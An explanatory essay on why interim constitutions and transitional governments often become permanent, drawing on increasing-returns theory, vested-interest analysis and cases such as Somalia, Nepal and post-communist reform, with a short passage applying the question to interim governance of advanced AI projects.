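# How Provisional Political Orders Become Permanent, and What Changes When Their Holders Control Advanced AI

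## What a provisional order is, and when it counts as hardened

A provisional order is a set of governing rules or offices that people adopt on the stated understanding that it will be replaced. Examples include interim constitutions, transitional governments and temporary treaties. Most end, some within months, but others last for generations, as Germany's Basic Law of 1949 has. Four mechanisms can make a temporary arrangement last: it may become more attractive the longer people use it (increasing returns), the people who benefit from it may control the process for replacing it, people may prefer it because it already exists (status quo bias), and renegotiating it may be more of a burden than anyone wants to take on.

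The holder is the person, party, state or organisation that exercises power under the provisional order. The exit is the procedure for ending and replacing that order. The definitive settlement is the lasting arrangement due to replace it. The word "stated" in the definition matters because a promise of replacement can be insincere from the start. Iraq's interim constitution of 1970 was a provisional order even though it was still in force when the American-led invasion toppled the government in 2003.

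### The main types

Interim constitutions are the best-documented type of provisional order. *Interim Constitutions* (Zulueta-Fülscher 2015), a study for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, defines one as a constitution that declares itself the supreme law, applies for a limited time, and provides for a process for producing its successor. Supremacy distinguishes it from a peace agreement, which is a contract between warring sides and depends mostly on their continued consent. Zulueta-Fülscher counted 30 interim constitutions from 1990 to 2015, 20 of them in countries affected by armed conflict. Eighteen led to a final constitution, three led to another interim one, and nine were still in force in September 2015.

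A provisional order can be meant for a limited time without having a fixed end date. About a third of the 30 texts set no deadline for either the interim period or drafting the successor. The legal scholar Ozan Varol uses the term "temporary constitution" for a stricter kind, which lapses on its expiry date unless legislators re-enact it through the regular amendment procedure (Albert, 2013, *Interview with Ozan Varol*). A text without an expiry date stays in force until a successor replaces it, however late that is. South Sudan has had a transitional constitution since 2011, and its government now intends to hold elections before finishing the permanent text. The European Union warned that this could leave the country in "legal limbo" (Lasuba, 2026, *EU voices regret over constitution delay as govt pledges post-election process*).

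A transitional or interim government is a set of offices, with or without a new constitution behind it. IFIT's *Interim Governments* (2021), a guide from a non-governmental organisation that advises on negotiated transitions, defines it by its extraordinary mandate and extraordinary term, which runs until an ordinary government is elected. The definition excludes unelected rulers who promise no election within a reasonable time, and the cabinet that handles routine business between one ordinary government and the next. *Between States* (Shain and Linz, 1995) distinguishes four kinds according to who governs: the opposition, incumbents and opposition together, the incumbents alone as caretakers, or the United Nations.

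Interim governments tend to be short. IFIT puts the typical term at 6 to 18 months, power-sharing deals aside. Bangladesh fits: Muhammad Yunus headed an interim government there after the uprising of 2024, and it gave way to an elected one after the vote of February 2026, as Abebe, Hickey and colleagues, in *Annual Review of Constitution-Building*, recount. The interim constitutions that Zulueta-Fülscher could follow to their end lasted 3.5 years on average. One likely reason for the gap is that an election is an easier exit. Its procedure is familiar, and the parties can hold one while agreeing on very little else, whereas a final constitution requires them to agree on a text. (In Bangladesh the constitutional reforms that voters endorsed on the same day have since stalled.)

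States also make provisional arrangements with one another. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) cites the precedent of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, whose members began with a governance structure they had committed to renegotiate after a certain number of years.

### Why parties choose something temporary

Drafters usually want their work to last, so a choice to limit its duration needs explaining. *Playing for constitutional time* (Ginsburg and Alston, 2017) treats the interim constitution as a deliberate manipulation of time, because it puts a time limit on a form of law that people expect to endure. The fullest account of the motive comes from research on a related subject, constitutional clauses that name a question and leave the answer to later legislation. *Deciding not to decide* (Ginsburg and Dixon, 2011) found at least one such clause in 579 of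 the 981 constitutions in its sample, and explains them by decision costs and error costs. Decision costs are the burdens of reaching agreement now, and error costs are the losses that follow if the agreement turns out to be wrong. Both matter more for a whole constitution than for a single clause.

Time pressure is the most obvious source of decision costs. A country whose government has just fallen needs rules within weeks. In Syria, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, the new president appointed a drafting committee on 2 March 2025 and signed its interim declaration on 13 March. Eleven days is too short to negotiate a lasting constitution.

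Disagreement causes the same difficulties even when there is time. Parties conceal what they would accept, hold out for better terms, and bring up old grievances. Deferral lowers the stakes, because a side that loses an argument over an interim rule may still win it later. Somalia's provisional constitution of 2012 is an example. According to Jawari's *On the Finalization of the Constitutional Review Process in Somalia*, its drafters could not agree on several basic questions about the state and considered their work unfinished, so they built in a review that was due to end in August 2016.

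Uncertainty would be a reason to delay settling the rules even if the drafters agreed with one another. Ginsburg and Dixon give the example of Taiwan in the 1990s, where the opposition Democratic Progressive Party pressed for limits on the president because it expected to do better in parliamentary elections. In 2000 it won the presidency and was constrained by the controls it had asked for. A party that cannot foresee which rules will suit it has good reason not to fix them yet, and so does a drafter who cares only about the public good but cannot foresee what the rules will do.

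Ginsburg and Dixon also name the weak point. The successors to whom drafters leave a question may simply never give it priority.

### Hardening, and two things that look like it

A provisional order hardens when its chance of being replaced falls over time for reasons other than a fresh decision that it is best. Long life alone is poor evidence of hardening. Suppose each order in a group has a steady 20 per cent chance of ending each year. About 11 per cent, or roughly three out of 30, will still be there after ten years, but none of them will have hardened, because their chance of ending never fell.

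Pooled statistics can also mislead because they combine orders with different chances of ending. Take ten orders that each have a 50 per cent chance of ending every year, and ten that each have a 10 per cent chance. In the first year about 30 per cent of the pool ends. By the third year the figure is about 19 per cent, because most of the orders likely to end quickly have gone. The rate falls even though no order has become harder to replace. The nine interim constitutions still in force in 2015 also need careful interpretation, because four of them dated from 2012 or later and had not yet reached the 3.5-year average. One of those four, Thailand's, was replaced by a new constitution in 2017. Identifying hardening therefore requires examining what has changed within each case.

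Approval can look like hardening. If the parties compare the interim rules with a worked-out alternative that they are free to choose, and keep the rules, replacement becomes less likely, but only because they preferred what they had. Whether such a comparison took place is what separates approval from hardening. It is not clear that one did in Hungary, where, as Zulueta-Fülscher notes, the interim constitution of 1989 became permanent after a second stage of drafting failed. Surviving a formal redraft does not prove approval either. Varol's *Constitutional Stickiness* points to evidence that existing provisions often survive amendment and replacement even when they are arbitrary, suboptimal or out of date. Similarly, Zulueta-Fülscher found that among the 21 interim constitutions that had successors, the choice between republic and monarchy, or between a presidential and a parliamentary system,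 rarely changed in the next text. Much of an order's content can therefore carry on after the order itself has ended.

Delay can also be mistaken for hardening. In a delay, people want a replacement, or at least do not mind one, but cannot organise it in time. Nepal's interim constitution of 2007 gave an elected assembly two years to write the permanent one. The assembly extended its deadline four times before it was dissolved in May 2012, a second assembly missed its own deadline in February 2015, and the final constitution arrived that September. The delays came from real disagreements, including over the number of provinces and the form of federal government. An observer in 2013 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the interim constitution had become permanent. More time, a mediator or a better drafting procedure can end this kind of delay, but should help much less once an order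 has hardened.

Real cases mix delay with deliberate stalling. Zulueta-Fülscher cites three reasons the legal scholar Hallie Ludsin gives for interim constitutions lasting longer than planned: a rushed process that leaves no time for tempers to cool, a refusal to compromise (perhaps because a party benefits from stalling), and a refusal to let the wider population share in the drafting. The first is a matter of delay. A party that stalls for its own benefit is a different problem, but the two look much the same from outside.

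Somalia's parliament passed the last amendments to the country's provisional constitution on 4 March 2026, nearly ten years after the review was due to end. International IDEA's *Tracking Constitutional Change* (2026) reports that the text still needed a referendum at the end of June to become permanent. Disputes between the federal government and the member states took up much of the lost time. *From Provisional to Permanent Constitution* (Schmidt 2026) notes that the amendments also lengthen the terms of parliament and president from four years to five, and that the speaker has said this covers the people now in office. It adds that the opposition had already accused the president of using the review to put off elections. Syria's transition is too recent to classify. Its constitutional declaration sets a five-year transition and contains no roadmap to a final constitution. Abebe and colleagues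 suggest watching who gets to define the pace and the end point in such cases.

### The exit condition

A small piece of arithmetic helps to keep the possibilities apart. Take any party *i* whose consent the exit requires. Let *N* be what the new settlement is worth to that party, *K* what continuing under the provisional order is worth to it, and *c* its reopening cost, meaning the time, effort and risk of negotiating afresh. The party consents if

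*N* − *K* − *c* > 0

and replacement happens only if this holds for every party whose consent is needed. This exit condition is an expository device. It is not a tested model, and the numbers that go into it below are invented and have no natural unit. What it does is force the question of which quantity has moved, and for whom.

In the base example there are three parties. A is the holder; B and C are not, and all three must agree.

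| Party | New settlement (*N*) | Continuing (*K*) | Reopening cost (*c*) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (holder) | 46 | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 42 | 30 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 42 | 30 | 4 | 8 |

Every party's net gain is above zero, so the parties replace the order. A gains least from leaving because it gets more out of the present arrangement than the others do. If continuing became worth 42 to A instead of 40, A's net gain would be zero and the order would stay, even though B and C would still gain 16 between them by ending it. It would take a change four times as large to bring B's or C's net gain to zero. When replacing the order requires unanimity, the outcome depends on the party with the smallest net gain, which will often be the holder.

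Increasing returns raise *K* for most or all of the parties, while benefits to those who control the exit raise it for a party that can block that exit. Status quo bias raises a party's estimate of *K* without changing its real value, and a harder negotiation raises *c*.

Approval and delay can both look like hardening, but the calculation treats them differently. With approval, the parties have compared *N* with *K* and found that *N* is not enough better to be worth having. With delay, the sum may be positive for every party but nobody has managed to convene the meeting, or there may be no agreed *N* to evaluate, as in Somalia after 2012. The second possibility shows a limit of the calculation, which assumes that there is a single proposal. It also leaves out payments between the parties, so it can't account for B and C buying A's consent.

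Hardening is not bad by definition. If *K* rises because the interim rules have come to work well, and nobody ever reviews them, the order has hardened. People may be better off as a result, but they never made the decision they had promised themselves.

### Why the question comes up about AI

That promised decision carries unusual weight in some proposals about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. Whoever builds AGI has to give it an aim and decide who commands it. Both choices raise questions that people have never resolved, such as what makes a future good, whose interests count and who should rule. Some proposals postpone these questions by giving the first very capable systems a minimal aim, such as preventing catastrophe and leaving later choices open, or by giving power to an interim governing body, as Forethought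 suggests for the first AGI project. People would take up the questions of value later. This is the argument from error costs on a much larger scale. Forethought holds that designing an ideal world government for the period after AGI is very hard, and that people will do it much better once they have thought longer and can use AGI to help. The argument works only if the interim ends, because otherwise an arrangement that nobody defended as the right answer becomes permanent. The usual pressure on holders to leave might also be missing, since Forethought considers it possible that the first project would gain so large an advantage that nobody else could make it hand power back.

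## Checking for increasing returns

A provisional order can become hard to replace even if nobody tries to keep it. Officials learn its rules, firms sign contracts under them, and every year the arrangement is worth a little more to the people who live with it. Economists call this increasing returns. The political scientist Paul Pierson did much to bring the idea into the study of government. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) introduces it with a game of chance.

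### The Polya urn

In mathematics, a Polya urn process starts with one red ball and one black ball in a very large urn. You draw one ball without looking, return it with another of the same colour, and repeat until the urn is full.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of red on the next draw is two in three. After ten red draws in a row, 11 of the 12 balls are red and the chance is about 92 per cent. Because every red draw makes the next one more likely, the urn gives ten reds in a row once in 11 attempts, whereas a fair coin gives ten heads in a row once in 1,024.

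Early draws matter most because the urn is nearly empty when they happen. If the first ball added is red, the share of red rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Adding a red ball to an urn with 50 of each colour raises it only to about 50.5 per cent. The mix therefore changes a lot at the start and then settles, and it can settle at any ratio. Pierson notes that a hundred trials would probably end in a hundred different ratios. Anyone who saw only the full urn, and found it mostly red, would be tempted to explain the result by some quality of red balls, when it came from chance in the early draws.

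Some writers use "path dependence" for any case in which earlier events affect later ones. Pierson uses it only for cases in which earlier steps make further steps in the same direction more likely. The narrower sense is the useful one here, because the broader one also covers cases in which earlier events work against permanence. For example, an interim government that behaves badly may provoke a reaction that gets it replaced sooner.

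### Arthur's model of adoption

In the urn, the extra ball is just a rule. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave a reason for it in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), which replaced the balls with people choosing between two technologies, A and B. The famous version appeared in 1989, after 14 rewrites according to IIASA, the research institute that issued the original.

Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks A or B for good. Half are R-types, who start with a preference for A, and half are S-types, who start with a preference for B. Write *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> for the numbers who have already chosen each. The payoffs are:

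| | Choosing A | Choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | *a*<sub>R</sub> + *r* × *n*<sub>A</sub> | *b*<sub>R</sub> + *r* × *n*<sub>B</sub> |
| S-type | *a*<sub>S</sub> + *s* × *n*<sub>A</sub> | *b*<sub>S</sub> + *s* × *n*<sub>B</sub> |

The *a* and *b* terms are what each technology is worth to that type before anyone has adopted it, and *r* and *s* are what each earlier adopter adds. An S-type abandons its first preference and picks A once

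*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub> > (*b*<sub>S</sub> − *a*<sub>S</sub>) / *s*

Suppose S-types prefer B by 2 and each adopter of an option adds 0.1 to its value. S-types will choose A once it leads by more than 2 / 0.1 = 20 adopters. Every later arrival, of either type, also chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. The same calculation, using the R-types' preference for A, gives the lead B needs before R-types choose it.

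Until one of those thresholds is crossed, each type follows its own taste, and each adopter raises or lowers A's lead by one, as if by coin toss. If the R-types' preference for A is also worth 2, the contest ends when either technology leads by 21, which takes 441 adopters on average. Nobody can predict the winner, but tastes shift the odds. If R-types preferred A by 4, B would need a lead of more than 40 to win them over, and A would prevail about two times in three.

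Intervening also costs more the later it happens. When A leads by 21, an S-type gains only 0.1 by choosing A over B, so a subsidy to B slightly above 0.1 would keep S-types choosing B and the contest open. A hundred adopters later, the subsidy would have to exceed 10.1. Arthur contrasts this with diminishing returns, where *r* and *s* are negative. In that case, the technology that falls behind becomes the more attractive one, the shares settle near half each, and the order of arrival doesn't affect the final shares.

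The model needs some adjustment to fit a provisional order. A country has only one constitution in force at a time, so constitutions don't compete for market share. Instead, people choose, one after another, whether to arrange their affairs around the interim rules or wait for the successor. A judge who writes a long commentary on the interim text has chosen to rely on it, as has a company that signs a thirty-year lease with an interim ministry. Each decision to rely on the interim rules can make the next one safer.

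Arthur also says that the pull towards a single winner can fade if the gains from experience run out and returns level off. This matters for constitutions because officials can learn a set of rules only once. The value of continuing probably rises fastest in the first few years, so a rapid early rise is poor evidence of what the tenth year will add.

### Four sources, and what to look for

Arthur later named four conditions that give a technology increasing returns: set-up costs, learning, coordination and what he called adaptive expectations. Douglass North, an economic historian, argued in 1990 that institutions have all four. Pierson reports North's argument that people adapt to whatever rules they find, so that where the rules reward piracy, for example, they invest in getting better at it.

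In all four cases, an asset counts toward increasing returns only if it would be lost or have to be rebuilt when the regime changes. If the definitive settlement could take it over, the asset is worth as much under the new settlement as under the old order, so it gives people no reason to avoid switching.

**Set-up costs.** When an option is expensive to start and cheap to run, people have good reason to stay with it. An interim electoral commission needs offices, trained staff and a voter roll before it can hold its first election, and the second election costs far less. Pierson argues that the old investment keeps producing benefits, while a replacement may need large new investment before it produces any. The money already spent is not itself a reason to continue. The check is therefore to list what a successor would have to rebuild. A permanent commission could probably keep the voter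 roll, but not the regional offices if the new constitution redrew the regions.

**Learning effects** occur when people get better at using a system and use what they learn to improve it. In an interim order, the signs are handbooks, training courses, cases that take less and less time, and court judgments that cite earlier judgments on the interim text. Some of this knowledge is easy to use in a new order, such as the skills of an accountant in an interim finance ministry. Ten years of rulings on the exact wording of an interim bill of rights lose much of their use if the wording changes, but Varol's evidence on the survival of old provisions suggests that drafters often copy the wording, in which case the rulings lose little.

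The effect continues after the original staff leave. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, the economic historian Paul David (1994) likens the information channels and codes that an organisation needs to highly durable capital, and offers this as one reason why history has such a hold on institutions. An agency's forms, files and habits of classification can outlast everyone who designed them. Software built around those forms, including AI systems, would be the same kind of asset.

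**Coordination.** The benefit to each user rises as others use the same thing, especially when it has to work with other things, as cars do with roads and fuel stations. The equivalent in an interim order is the documents that refer to it. An interim ministry grants a mining licence, a bank lends against the licence, and a regional government budgets for its share of the royalties. North thought such webs of institutions were more powerful than any single institution, and wrote that they produce "massive increasing returns". An investigator can count the contracts, licences, loans and local laws that name the interim body, and check how many provide for its successor. Contracts that don't may hold the order in place more firmly than those that do, even if there are far fewer of them.

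Coordination may also matter less for constitutions than for keyboards, because a state can move everyone on the same day and so spare them the disadvantage a typist faces in changing keyboard alone. Pierson gives the example of Britain's shift to the metric system, which the government brought about by law and a market might never have managed. He calls it a modest case, because switching costs were low and the main difficulty was coordination. Even after a simultaneous switch, all the linked documents have to be rewritten, which can be a lot of work.

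**Adaptive expectations.** People want to back the option that will last, so they act on their forecasts, and their actions help the forecasts come true. Political parties are the clearest example. If they expect the interim electoral rules to govern the next election, they recruit candidates, form alliances and choose leaders to suit those rules, and then have more to lose from new ones. People's actions are better evidence of their expectations than their announcements. Signs that they expect the interim order to last include leases that run well beyond the date set for replacement, parties that prepare for a second election under interim rules, and officials who leave secure jobs elsewhere for posts in an interim agency. Expectations can also change faster than trained staff or case law can be replaced. If people come to believe in a date for the new settlement, they will prepare for that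 instead.

Political parties are harder to classify because they may also control whether the interim rules end. If only the governing party has organized itself around those rules, the case is mostly one of beneficiaries with a veto. If opposition parties have done so too, the gain from keeping the rules is widely shared, as we would expect under increasing returns.

### Why politics may be especially prone to them

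Pierson gives four reasons for expecting increasing returns in politics. The most basic is that political action is collective. A worker with a bad employer can look for another job alone, but a citizen who wants a new constitution needs many others to act too. Organising takes a lot of effort at the start, and the side that finishes second often gets nothing, so people watch one another and join the side that seems likely to win. An opposition that might campaign to end an interim order can therefore stay small just because people expect it to stay small.

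Political life is also full of rules that bind even the people who dislike them. Because people cannot easily opt out, they adapt by acquiring skills, relationships and even identities that suit those rules.

Authority can be self-reinforcing, because whoever makes the rules can rewrite them to gain more power. Pierson treats this mechanism as distinct from anything in Arthur or North. It benefits some people at the expense of others, so it needs a separate check.

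His remaining reason is that politics is hard to interpret. A firm that makes a poor product sees its sales fall, but a poor interim constitution leads to slow courts, quarrels over revenue and disappointing growth, any of which might have other causes. People interpret such evidence to fit the beliefs they already hold, so those beliefs become self-reinforcing too.

Other features of politics also make an established course harder to reverse. Political institutions seldom face competitors that can replace them, and designers often deliberately make rules difficult to change. Politicians also have short time horizons. Pierson quotes David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 declined to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term finances because they were "some other guy's problem". Replacing an interim constitution presents politicians with a similar choice,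 since the quarrels come now and most of the benefits go to later governments.

The evidence for all this is weaker than the argument. Pierson cites work by Theda Skocpol on 58 American voluntary associations that had each, at some time since the 1830s, enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population (or half that, for groups open to one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. Positive feedback would explain this impressive persistence, but so would steady demand for what the associations offered. As with interim constitutions, we cannot infer the cause from survival alone, and Pierson accepts that hypotheses about long sequences of events in a handful of countries are difficult to test.

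### Would somebody profit from fixing the mistake?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that increasing returns often trap people in bad choices. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis 1995) separates three situations that others tend to conflate. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known it would. In the third, people knew, or could have known, of a feasible alternative worth more than it cost, and still failed to take it. Only the third, which they call a remediable error, would show that something had gone wrong with the choice, and they argue that it is rare because people can profit by correcting it.

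Their argument is easiest to follow with a simpler example of Arthur's, in which all adopters are alike. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reproduce its payoffs, of which these are a selection:

| Earlier adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and takes A. The next compares a little over 10 with 4 and also takes A. Everyone ends up with A, although B would have been better for a large group.

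Suppose somebody owns B, perhaps through a patent. To make B as good as A for early adopters, the owner could pay the first adopter 6 and the eleventh 3, while the twenty-first would need nothing. If payoffs rise evenly between the entries in the table, the subsidies total about 63. By the hundredth adopter B yields almost 34, against 10 for anyone who starts on A alone, so the owner can recover the money many times over by charging latecomers. The owner of A could also bid, but has less to offer because A creates less value in total. Adopters who could foresee how many others would follow might choose B without a subsidy.

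The best-known real case is the typewriter keyboard. In 1985 David argued that the QWERTY layout of the 1870s had survived only because typists trained on the machines that offices owned and offices bought the machines that typists knew. He accepted a claim that typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival layout of the 1930s would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis traced most of the evidence for the rival layout's superiority to Dvorak himself. As a lieutenant commander, he had supervised a much-cited US Navy study, which they found was rigged in favour of his design. Several other studies found that his layout had little or no advantage. Liebowitz and Margolis make a similar case about video recorders. Sony's Beta format had a two-year head start, but VHS was outselling it in the United States within months of launching there because VHS tapes ran longer.

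This seriously weakens the claim that small accidents commonly leave markets with inferior products. It does less to weaken the claim that an order can become entrenched, because QWERTY may have become harder to replace whether or not anything better existed.

Pierson replies that even an unavoidable error matters to anyone explaining why a society looks as it does. But his main answer is that the remedy depends on property rights, patents and capital markets, which have no close counterpart in politics. Nobody owns the definitive settlement, and nobody can patent a better constitution or borrow against the benefits it will bring in thirty years to compensate those who lose by it today. Liebowitz and Margolis largely agree, conceding in their 1998 article that bad arrangements outside markets "might have considerable permanence" because the people who would benefit from a change cannot write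 an enforceable contract to pay off the rulers who stand in its way.

They concede only part of this, citing research by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein on American state laws for limited liability companies. The earliest form of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one, so legislators had evidently kept looking for better versions. But fifty states can experiment at the same time and copy one another, whereas a country under an interim constitution has only its own, and nobody obviously profits from correcting a mistake in it. Pierson is therefore more convincing on this point. The objection still suggests checking whether anyone stands to gain enough from the new settlement to justify the money and effort needed to get it. A mediator, a foreign donor or a party that expects to win votes by finishing the constitution could partly fill the role of B's owner in the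 example.

### Increasing returns without lock-in, and lock-in without increasing returns

Scott Page, who works on mathematical models of social systems, makes a different criticism. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) uses more urn models to prove that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for the past to determine where a process ends up.

Increasing returns are not sufficient for path dependence. Suppose an urn starts with one maroon ball and two brown. Each maroon ball drawn is returned with one more maroon and one more brown. Each brown ball drawn is returned with extra brown balls, two in the first round, four in the second, six in the third, and so on. Drawing either colour makes that colour more likely next time, so both have increasing returns. Yet brown always takes over, because its returns are so much stronger. Page thinks the early car industry was like this.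 Petrol, steam and electric cars all became cheaper and more useful as they spread, but petrol could be carried to farms in cans and most Americans lived in the countryside, so he thinks petrol would have won almost every time. Arthur had thought petrol won because of a small lead in the late 1890s, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day.

Early events can shape the long-run outcome even without increasing returns. Suppose an urn holds one ball each of red, maroon, green and brown. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, while green and brown add each other in the same way. No colour adds more of itself, but each draw enlarges that colour's pair, so the early draws still decide which pair ends up with the larger share. Institutions can work like this. An interim electoral law may favour regional parties, and those parties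 may defend an interim revenue-sharing system that gives voters a reason to support them. Examining each institution separately for increasing returns would miss this loop.

Page's deeper claim is that history matters mostly because choosing one option excludes others. If buying a QWERTY typewriter only made other QWERTY typewriters more useful, people would eventually buy both QWERTY and rival typewriters. But each purchase also makes the rival less valuable, because most people want only one typewriter and learning a rare layout is a waste of effort when all the machines around use the common one. Limits on money, time, space and political attention have the same effect. For a constitution the exclusion is nearly complete, since a country can't run two at once. Building on interim rules may also use up resources that their successor would need. Money spent on interim courts is not available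 for permanent ones, and a political class worn out by one negotiation has less energy for another.

A rise in the value of continuing under the interim rules proves little by itself, because the value of the new settlement may be rising too. For instance, experience with the interim rules may have taught drafters what to put in the settlement. Judging a real case therefore requires looking at the difference between the two values.

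Page also cites a standard theorem about processes that have a limited number of states, can get from any state to any other, and move between them with odds that never change. The long-run pattern of such a process does not depend on its history. Similarly, an interim order with a constant chance of ending will eventually end, however much its early years shaped the later ones. Anyone who claims that history has made an interim order permanent must show either that its chance of ending has fallen or that it can no longer end.

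### Slow change inside an order that stays

The political scientist Kathleen Thelen also objected in 1999 that the theory makes the social world look too static. Political institutions keep changing after a Polya urn would have settled, and not only in rare moments of crisis. In later work with Wolfgang Streeck and with James Mahoney, Thelen described how small steps can change rules a great deal, as when legislators add new rules to old ones or officials use an existing rule for a new purpose.

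Pierson calls the challenge sensible and useful, and answers that increasing returns limit change without stopping it. Options that were once open may close, and change may stay within bounds, but only while the particular feedback keeps working. The investigator should therefore find out which feedback is at work, because that indicates what could end it. If contracts hold an interim order in place, the date when most of them expire is a natural opening for change. If the main support is expertise in the interim rules, a few years of training in the new ones may be enough.

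The objection also helps separate two questions that are easy to confuse in provisional orders: whether the rules change and whether the promised replacement arrives. Somalia's constitution, for example, remained provisional even after parliament had finished amending it. Repeated amendment can even reduce the pressure for replacement, because each repair makes the interim text more tolerable. An observer who took the amendments as evidence that the provisional order was not becoming permanent could therefore be badly wrong. But it could also be wrong to take steady amendment as evidence that the order is becoming permanent, since the parties may be using it to work out their definitive settlement one chapter at a time.

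### Ten years added to the base example

The exit condition can be used to measure the effect of increasing returns. In the base example, the holder, A, would gain a net 2 by replacing the provisional order, and B and C would gain 8 each. Suppose that ten years of use add 5 to the value of continuing for everyone, through developments such as trained officials and settled case law, and that nothing else changes.

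| Party | New settlement (*N*) | Continuing (*K*) | Reopening cost (*c*) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (holder) | 46 | 45 | 4 | −3 |
| B | 42 | 35 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 42 | 35 | 4 | 3 |

The gains still add up to 3, so the three parties together would benefit from replacing the order. But A would now lose, and replacement requires A's consent, so the order stays. This happens even though nobody has behaved badly and A has benefited no more from the passing years than B or C.

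If the 5 accrues evenly at 0.5 a year, A's gain from replacement reaches zero after four years, while B and C still want replacement until the sixteenth. The total gain, which began at 18, reaches zero after twelve years, when continuing has become worth 6 more to each party. A's refusal therefore leaves the group worse off between the fourth and twelfth years. After that, keeping the interim order is the better choice in total, although no one ever deliberately chose it.

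The result depends heavily on how much the new settlement could inherit. If more than 3 of the 5 carried over, because the successor kept the staff, honoured the contracts and repeated most of the wording, A's net gain would be positive again and all three would agree to replace the order. B and C could also try to buy A's consent. They stand to gain 6 between them and A needs a little over 3, so a bargain is possible if A can trust them to pay once it has given up its veto.

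## Checking whether those who benefit control the exit

In the last example, the holder blocked replacement even though ten years of use had helped every party equally. Gains are seldom so even. An interim arrangement gives some people offices, contracts or revenue that they would not otherwise have. They then have a vested interest, meaning a stake in the arrangement that the arrangement itself created. Two questions help to show whether that stake will make the arrangement permanent: who gains from it, and can those people stop its replacement? The question of who gains comes first because a veto is a danger only if its holder has a reason to use it. A general who could stop a new constitution, but would do just as well under it, has no reason to block it. Customs officers who would lose their jobs under the same constitution do have a reason, but they can do little to stop it if nobody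 needs their consent.

### Who would lose from the change

Asking who is doing well can be a misleading way to identify the beneficiaries. In *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), the economist Gordon Tullock asked why many government programmes that seem designed to help an industry leave the people in it no better off than anyone else. He explained that such a programme enriches its first beneficiaries, but later entrants have to pay for the same advantage.

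Taxi licences are the standard example. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, and the higher fares add 5,000 a year to the profit on each licensed cab. At 5 per cent interest, a lasting income of that size is worth 100,000, so a licence will sell for about that much. A driver who got one free when the scheme began and then sells it has made 100,000. The buyer collects the extra 5,000 a year but could have earned the same in interest on the purchase money, and so makes only an ordinary living. If the city then abolishes the limit, the licence becomes worthless and the buyer loses 100,000, perhaps with a loan still to repay.

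Real prices have been far higher. According to The Troy Messenger's *The unintended consequences of Uber*, a New York licence once cost $1.2 million, and most owners had bought theirs from someone else. A briefing note on licence schemes by the DC Office of the Chief Financial Officer also concluded that the gains come only once, because later owners pay for them in the purchase price. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, extended the idea to state universities. The first students at South Carolina's state university did well because degrees were scarce. Later students did about as well as if they had gone straight to work, but those enrolled at any given time would still have lost if the university had closed.

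Interim orders create assets of this kind too. A company may buy a mining licence from the firm that first obtained it from an interim ministry. Officials may also have paid for their posts. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, quotes a press report from India in which a junior engineer's job in a development authority cost a bribe of 10 million rupees. Someone who paid that much for a post under an interim government would need the government to last until they had earned the money back. It is therefore more useful to ask what each group would lose on the day the order ended than what it has made so far.

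The price of such an asset is also evidence of how long buyers expect the order to last. If they thought the taxi limit would end in two years, they would pay only about 9,300 for a licence. A price near 100,000 means they expect it to continue indefinitely.

Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, points out that a licence scheme is hard to phase out because nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value. Dublin partly solved this by compensating established operators with new licences, which they could sell to newcomers. Ride-hailing companies later broke the trap from outside, so Kay's view that the harm from such schemes was irreversible now looks too strong. Licence prices fell by more than 25 per cent in many American cities, and Philadelphia sold some permits for $80,000 after hoping they would fetch nearly $500,000. Their losses gave the owners a motive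 to resist, and they fought hard, but they had no veto over a competitor that didn't need their consent, and an interim constitution rarely faces a competitor of that sort.

### Winners who stopped halfway

The best evidence on beneficiaries who stall a transition comes from economic reform in the former communist countries. After 1989, many of their governments set out to replace central planning with markets, and several got stuck partway. Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, argued that the main obstacle was the people who had gained most from the first steps. Most analysts had expected opposition from the losers instead. They thought reform would make life worse before it made it better, and that unemployed workers and pensioners would vote the reformers out.

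Their gains came from the gaps between reformed and unreformed parts of the economy. Once a country opened its foreign trade but kept domestic prices low, the manager of a state enterprise could obtain subsidised oil and sell it abroad at the world price. Others took cheap state credit meant for production and lent it out at high interest. Each further reform would have closed one of these gaps, so the winners, who had supported reform at first, began to resist once the next step would cost them more than it brought them. They had no wish to return to communism, but they benefited most if the transition stayed unfinished.

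To test this, Hellman left out six countries affected by war and sorted the rest into four groups, using a World Bank index of how far each had freed its prices and trade and let private firms enter the market. He measured how uneven each country's reforms were by calculating how widely its ratings varied across nine areas of reform, each scored from 1 to 4. Freeing prices while leaving monopolies alone, for instance, produces a wide variation. The two intermediate groups had the most uneven reforms, the largest increases in inequality and the deepest falls in output.

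| Group | Rise in inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 | Fall in output, 1989 to 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced reformers | 18% | 19.4% |
| High intermediate | 43% | 35.2% |
| Low intermediate | 53% | 43% |
| Slow reformers | 30% | 28.3% |

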